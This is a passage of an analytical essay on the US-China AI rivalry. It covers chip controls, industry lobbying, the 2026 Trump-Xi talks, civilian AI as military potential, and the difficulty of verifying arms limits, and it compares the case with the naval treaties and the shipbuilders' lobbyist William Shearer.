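If Washington would have adopted the same policies without company lobbying, the companies' rhetoric added little to the tension. The strongest evidence that it would have is the chip controls, which began a month before ChatGPT was released, when AI developers were still small businesses. The government probably has its own reasons for the controls, since they have cost Nvidia billions of dollars and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed making them stricter.

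American defence circles had been worried since China published its AI plan in 2017. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviewed academic and policy writing on the rivalry and found that the idea of an AI cold war came largely from state actors and policy pundits, who saw AI as important to national security and ideological competition.

Companies' warnings have sometimes failed to persuade officials. According to The New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

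He and Heeks seem to contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh, who emphasises the technology industry, but part of the disagreement is about how to classify people. Schmidt had run Google and then chaired a government commission. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with links to OpenAI and Anthropic, funded think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's views, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in government offices. Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its main funder. One researcher could count such people as part of the industry and another as policy experts.

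The change of administration in 2025 is better evidence of industry influence. Trump's advisers included David Sacks, who had invested in AI companies, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Under them, the same talk of a race supported a different policy. Biden's officials had tried to win by keeping chips from China, whereas Sacks wanted the world, including China, to run on American technology. If fear of China alone had determined the policy, new officials would probably not have changed it so much. But Trump may have chosen these advisers because he already agreed with them.

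Some form of chip controls would probably have come without any lobbying. Companies seem to have had more influence on the other policies that governments justified by citing the race, especially deregulation. This limits the harm their rhetoric did abroad, because Beijing has much less reason to fear a weaker American safety law than a ban on chips. The main exceptions are requests for policies aimed directly at China, such as Anthropic's calls for tighter chip controls.

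### The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

Race rhetoric has not prevented diplomacy. Trump, who has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", met Xi three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time.

The May summit in Beijing produced little on AI beyond Bessent's promise of a protocol. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that the two sides signed nothing on AI guardrails. At the September summit in Washington, the governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel could help if, for example, an AI system from one country attacked computers in the other, and the first country's government had to explain that it had not ordered the attack.

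The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the September Trump-Xi summit had brought "no specific new AI developments". Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, adds that Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". The governments had agreed to talk about accidents but not to limit what either could build.

After the leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved. This is the most important commitment from the talks, but it is vague. Someone who approves an AI system's list of targets is "involved", even with only seconds to check it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

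The restrictions continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government issued its new rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved. The good mood may also depend on the two men, since Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

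Bessent's explanation for the talks is another reason to doubt that they will last. If Washington can discuss safety only while it is ahead, it may stop when China catches up. In May, the US government estimated its lead at only about eight months. China has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

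## Civilian products that add to military power

AI developers sell little to armed forces, but the models they sell to everyone else can make an army stronger. This is the starting point of the strongest argument that they drive escalation more than arms makers did. The argument has three premises:

- Models built for civilians also help with cyber operations, intelligence and weapons design.
- Civilian demand pays for far more AI development than defence budgets would.
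- A rival state cannot tell a developer's commercial growth from military preparation.

If civilian AI products add to military power, a developer adds to its country's military potential whenever its civilian business grows, even in a period of calm. An arms maker usually loses orders when tension eases, which slows the build-up. An AI developer may instead gain foreign customers, whose money helps pay for stronger models. Better relations between two states could then speed up the development of the AI capabilities that worry them.

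### What civilian models can do for an army

The evidence is strongest for cyber operations. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank to repair can also find it for an attacker. In 2025, Chinese state-supported hackers misused Claude Code, a civilian coding tool.

Intelligence agencies can use civilian models just as easily, because sorting intercepted messages is much like sorting a company's emails. *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed on November 30, 2026, lists stronger national security among AI's benefits, alongside scientific discoveries and new businesses.

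The claim about weapons design is more speculative. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could help attackers invent biological weapons, or weaken nuclear deterrence by helping a state find its enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if the attacker had superintelligence.

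An army also needs drones and experience of war, which AI developers do not supply with their models. The technology entrepreneur Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects military power to depend on drone factories, AI and its infrastructure, training data, and the ability to use them all. He thinks China leads in drone manufacturing but is short of battlefield data because it has not fought a war since 1979.

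### Civilian spending and military budgets

In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, estimated that AI made up roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget. That budget was then a little under $900 billion, so the military was spending about $9 billion a year on AI.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, which is about 70 times as much and roughly three-quarters of the whole defence budget. No government is likely to spend that much on military AI in peacetime. The table also includes Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus.

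| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion | 2026 |
| US military spending on AI, from Scharre's rough share | About $9 billion | One year, around 2025 |
| Anthropic's commitments for computing power | About $800 billion | Several years |
| Ceilings of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI developers | $800 million | Total |

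These figures measure different things. Much of the $650 billion pays for buildings, power supplies and chips that will be used to answer customers' questions or place advertisements, and Scharre's 1 percent depends on what one counts as AI. Military spending on AI may also have risen since he spoke. Even if it had grown fivefold, to $45 billion, the four companies would still be spending about 14 times as much.

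Even if only 2 percent of the civilian money produced something that armed forces could use, that would be $13 billion, more than the estimated military budget for AI. The Pentagon can get the result cheaply because investors and civilian customers have paid most of the cost of developing the models.

### How a rival reads commercial growth

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 that some security dilemmas are much worse than others, partly because attack is sometimes easier than defence. When it is, a state has an incentive to strike first in a crisis and has to respond quickly when its neighbour arms. Before 1914 most European leaders wrongly believed that attack was easier.

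The other reason is that a state's defensive weapons may look the same as those it would use to attack. A line of forts cannot advance into a neighbour's territory, so a state that relies on forts becomes safer without making its neighbour less safe. When defensive weapons are this distinct from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognise each other by what they build. They also get a warning when a state starts buying weapons for an attack, and they can agree to ban those weapons. The situation is most dangerous when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell the two kinds of weapon apart.

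Weapons are often hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which seem defensive, to cover its attack on Israel in 1973. A general-purpose AI model is harder to classify, because an observer has to work out first whether an army uses it at all, and then whether that army plans to attack.

A frightened government may also treat harmless activity as preparation for war. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to predict a surprise American attack. Scharre says one of its warning signs was American blood banks stockpiling blood. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they brought in, so the agents fed the system worthless reports. A new data centre would give such a government much more reason to worry than a blood bank, because an army really could use the data centre.

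But a commercial purpose can reassure a rival as well as confuse it. Jervis noted that states were more alarmed by a rival's railway or port if it had no commercial value, since the rival could then want it only for military reasons. Unlike a missile silo, a data centre with paying customers has an innocent explanation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They think this could change if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

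The third premise is therefore only partly right. Beijing knows that most of OpenAI's customers are civilians, so the company's growth alarms it less than an equally large arms programme would. But it still cannot tell how the US military will use the next model, even if OpenAI has good commercial reasons for building it.

### Why limits on AI are hard to check

States have often limited weapons that had civilian counterparts. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and found that two features mattered most for such limits: how easily an outsider could tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy used the technology, which they call integration.

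When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, states need inspectors to catch cheating on an agreement. But if the technology is in use almost everywhere, inspectors may see secrets unrelated to the agreement. The table shows how these two features of a technology combine.

| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range ballistic missiles: fewest obstacles to agreement | Nuclear fuel production: agreement possible with intrusive inspections |
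| **Many uses** | Warships: agreement possible with few or no inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors, but intelligence services could recognise a warship in a shipyard by its large guns, heavy armour and advanced engines. Nuclear technology is harder to judge from outside, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States accepted inspections of nuclear plants because these reveal little about the rest of a country's forces.

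A device that clears debris from orbit looks much like one that destroys satellites, so only inspections could have verified a ban on anti-satellite weapons. American officials feared that Soviet inspectors would learn about other military and commercial space systems. The two governments never reached an agreement on these weapons, although they did agree to detailed inspections of missiles.

Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and expect AI to fall into it. AI fits their description well because an army's model can run on the same chips as a bank's, developers train both in the same way, and a user can switch a model from one task to another almost at once. An inspector who looked closely enough to find out what a model was doing might also learn how it worked or see civilian customers' data.

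They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, since others can observe the effects of an action without inspecting the technology. One example is the commitment Trump and Xi reportedly made in November 2026 to involve a human in major military operations. But a state learns of a violation only after the damage is done.

Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 verdict may be too pessimistic about the largest models. Developers train these with huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from a few factories and use a great deal of electricity. States could count chips and watch large data centres more easily than they could search software. Some AI researchers have proposed an agreement to limit the computing power used in training and verify compliance by tracking chips. Charles Ferguson is right that many components of AI weapons, including drone designs and downloadable models, are easy to hide,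 but a data centre that can train a leading model is not.

If an agreement limited every large model, civilian or military, inspectors would not have to tell the two apart, which is the hardest part of checking compliance. They would only need to find out how large or capable a model is. Such an agreement would be easier to check, but it would restrict the products that developers sell to civilians.

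### What a limit would cost a developer

A limit on weapons reduces an arms maker's military sales. An AI developer would lose very little from a limit on how armed forces use its models, because military customers provide little of its revenue. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon contract to keep two such limits. Developers could therefore be useful allies for governments that want to ban particular military uses.

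A limit on how capable models may become would threaten a developer's main business. Anthropic has commitments of about $800 billion, roughly ten years of revenue at the rate Sacra estimated for October 2026. The company will probably struggle to pay for them unless its revenue keeps growing, and much of that growth depends on better models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI, and the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

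The chemical industry gives a hint of how companies might respond. It makes products for much of the civilian economy, and some of its plants could also make weapons. To protect their trade secrets, companies pressed for limits on inspections during the negotiations over the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention still came into force, so civilian companies with a lot to lose do not always prevent an agreement.

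A limit on every developer could even help some of them. Leading developers spend heavily on new models because a company that stops will lose customers to one that continues. If they all slowed down together, each could keep selling its existing models while spending less on the next one. The benefit would depend on whether a developer could reduce its commitments to buy computing power and whether free models from elsewhere caught up.

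### William Shearer at Geneva

American shipbuilders faced a similar threat in 1927, when the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to discuss limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The 1922 treaty had limited battleships but not the number of cruisers, so navies had begun competing in cruisers instead.

William Shearer, a lobbyist for a larger navy, later claimed credit for the conference's failure. Bethlehem Shipbuilding, Newport News Shipbuilding and American Brown Boveri, which had cruiser orders at stake, had sent him there. He gave American journalists technical information and arguments against a deal, and portrayed Britain as trying to keep the United States weak at sea. The journalists did not know that shipbuilders were paying him.

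Shearer's role became public in 1929, when he sued the companies for $258,000 on top of the roughly $51,000 they had already paid him. President Herbert Hoover condemned the shipbuilders' conduct, and a Senate committee opened an investigation. The executives testified that they had hired Shearer only as an observer, which is hard to reconcile with what he did in Geneva.

The shipbuilders had tried to protect their orders, but Shearer probably did not decide the outcome. Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer cruisers with heavier guns, so the two navies would have disagreed even without a lobbyist. In 1930, after the scandal, the same three governments agreed on cruiser limits in London, which suggests the shipbuilders could not stop an agreement that governments wanted.

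### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI's conduct in November 2026 looks like the opposite of Shearer's. In their essay, Altman and Brockman publicly proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that under the proposal developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

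OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Text comes to a model in small pieces called tokens. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Under Pachocki's plan, each developer would commit not to go below an agreed perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

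Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan also argued that perplexity was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on perplexity would push developers to do more reinforcement learning instead.

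The naval powers had met the same difficulty. After they limited battleships, they competed in cruisers instead, which the treaty had restricted only partly. Kaplan's objection is therefore serious, even though Anthropic has a commercial reason to resist a restrictive limit. He did not reject limits altogether, and his objection is a reason to find a better measure.

The two companies took some risk by publishing their figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Vaynman and Volpe describe the same problem between states, which have to reveal secrets to show that they are keeping an agreement. Outsiders could see a warship's size, but a rival government would have to trust a developer's perplexity figures or get access to its models.

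Neither company has yet accepted a limit that requires it to give anything up. OpenAI's limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and nobody has said where the first one would be set. In a June 2026 blog post, OpenAI had already called for coordinated action that could include slowing the most advanced development. The Decoder points out that the same post set the goal of building "an automated AI researcher", which would speed up that development.

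Anthropic also supports slowing down, but only if the rest of the industry does too. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company promises to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, which would make a future limit easier to check. Its condition that others join is reasonable, since a company that stopped alone would lose customers without making the world much safer. But the condition also means that Anthropic will not have to stop as long as one important competitor refuses.

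Unlike Shearer, who worked in secret against an agreement between governments, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public for agreements between companies. No government has yet proposed a binding limit on capability that would cut their sales. Their response to one would be a much better test of how far they differ from Shearer. The chemical companies' example suggests they might accept such a limit in principle but fight over inspections.

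### Scharre's case that this is not an arms race

Scharre rejects the idea that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. In an arms race, states respond to each other by spending heavily on weapons, and spending 1 percent of a defence budget on AI is too little to count. He calls the contest an "adoption competition", which the military that learns to use AI best will win. Having the technology first, or having the best version of it, matters less.

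His figure shows that the US military had not started a spending race by 2025. This is consistent with the argument about civilian products, which predicts that military budgets will stay small while capability grows quickly. If civilians pay for the models, a state can gain military potential without the spending that people usually associate with an arms race. A rival that watched only the Pentagon's AI budget would miss most of the growth in capability.

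Scharre's view of adoption is a stronger objection, because it suggests that a better civilian model adds little to military power until an army reorganises to use it. Armies often resist such changes. Cavalry officers, for example, were unenthusiastic about tanks. Scharre expects the largest changes in warfare to take decades.

The US military's record supports him. A Chinese planner who judged American military power by OpenAI's sales would greatly overestimate it. The United States has the world's leading AI developers, yet Charles Ferguson blames its poor results in the 2026 war with Iran on an obsolete force with too few drones. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to obtain 300,000 drones by 2027, while Ukraine, which has no comparable AI industry, expects to make ten million in 2026.

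But armed forces can adopt software much faster than they can replace aircraft and ships, as the Pentagon's quick switch away from Anthropic's models showed. Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption in cyber operations, which need no new vehicles. A rival also has to plan for what an army may be able to do in five or ten years, so slow adoption today offers little reassurance.

Scharre thinks AI could make war more likely even without an arms race. Governments cannot easily measure each other's AI, so two rivals may both expect to win a war that the weaker one would otherwise have avoided. He also fears that militaries could compete on speed, each giving machines more control because the other side's machines react faster than people can.

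Jervis's argument also gives reasons for hope. Satellite images and better intelligence let the United States see Russia's preparations before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Drones in Ukraine make it hard to gather troops for an attack without being seen, which has helped keep the front lines still. If AI mainly helps defenders in this way, his argument implies that both sides could have more of it without becoming much less safe.

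### The spread of capability to both sides

If rivals soon obtain similar models, neither gains a lasting advantage, and each has less reason to fear the other's commercial success. The American lead is already short, at about eight months. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to erase any lead. OpenAI also says that today's most advanced capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories", partly because of open models.

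This weakens the fear that one company's products could give its country permanent dominance. Civilian AI could still be harmful, because two states can both become more dangerous while the balance between them stays the same. An eight-month lead might also tempt a government to use its advantage in a crisis before the other side caught up.

Arms makers have long been accused of supplying both sides, and the spread of open models raises a similar complaint about AI developers. Boeing's agent in China supplied both sides to win orders. Meta had no military customer in China and no wish to arm it, but military applications have been built there on its Llama models, so a civilian product can help the armed forces of its home country's main foreign rival.

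An agreement might be easier to reach if the two sides were equally advanced. Many scholars think states accept arms limits only when neither is far ahead, and Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to discuss limits until it catches up with the United States. They doubt equality would be enough for technologies in the dead zone, since each side still couldn't check what the other was doing.

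Capabilities also spread to countries outside the rivalry. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI, because these wars show which systems work and spread that knowledge. They cite an existing exchange of knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In their view, whether this makes a war between great powers more likely depends partly on whether the new systems favour attackers or defenders.
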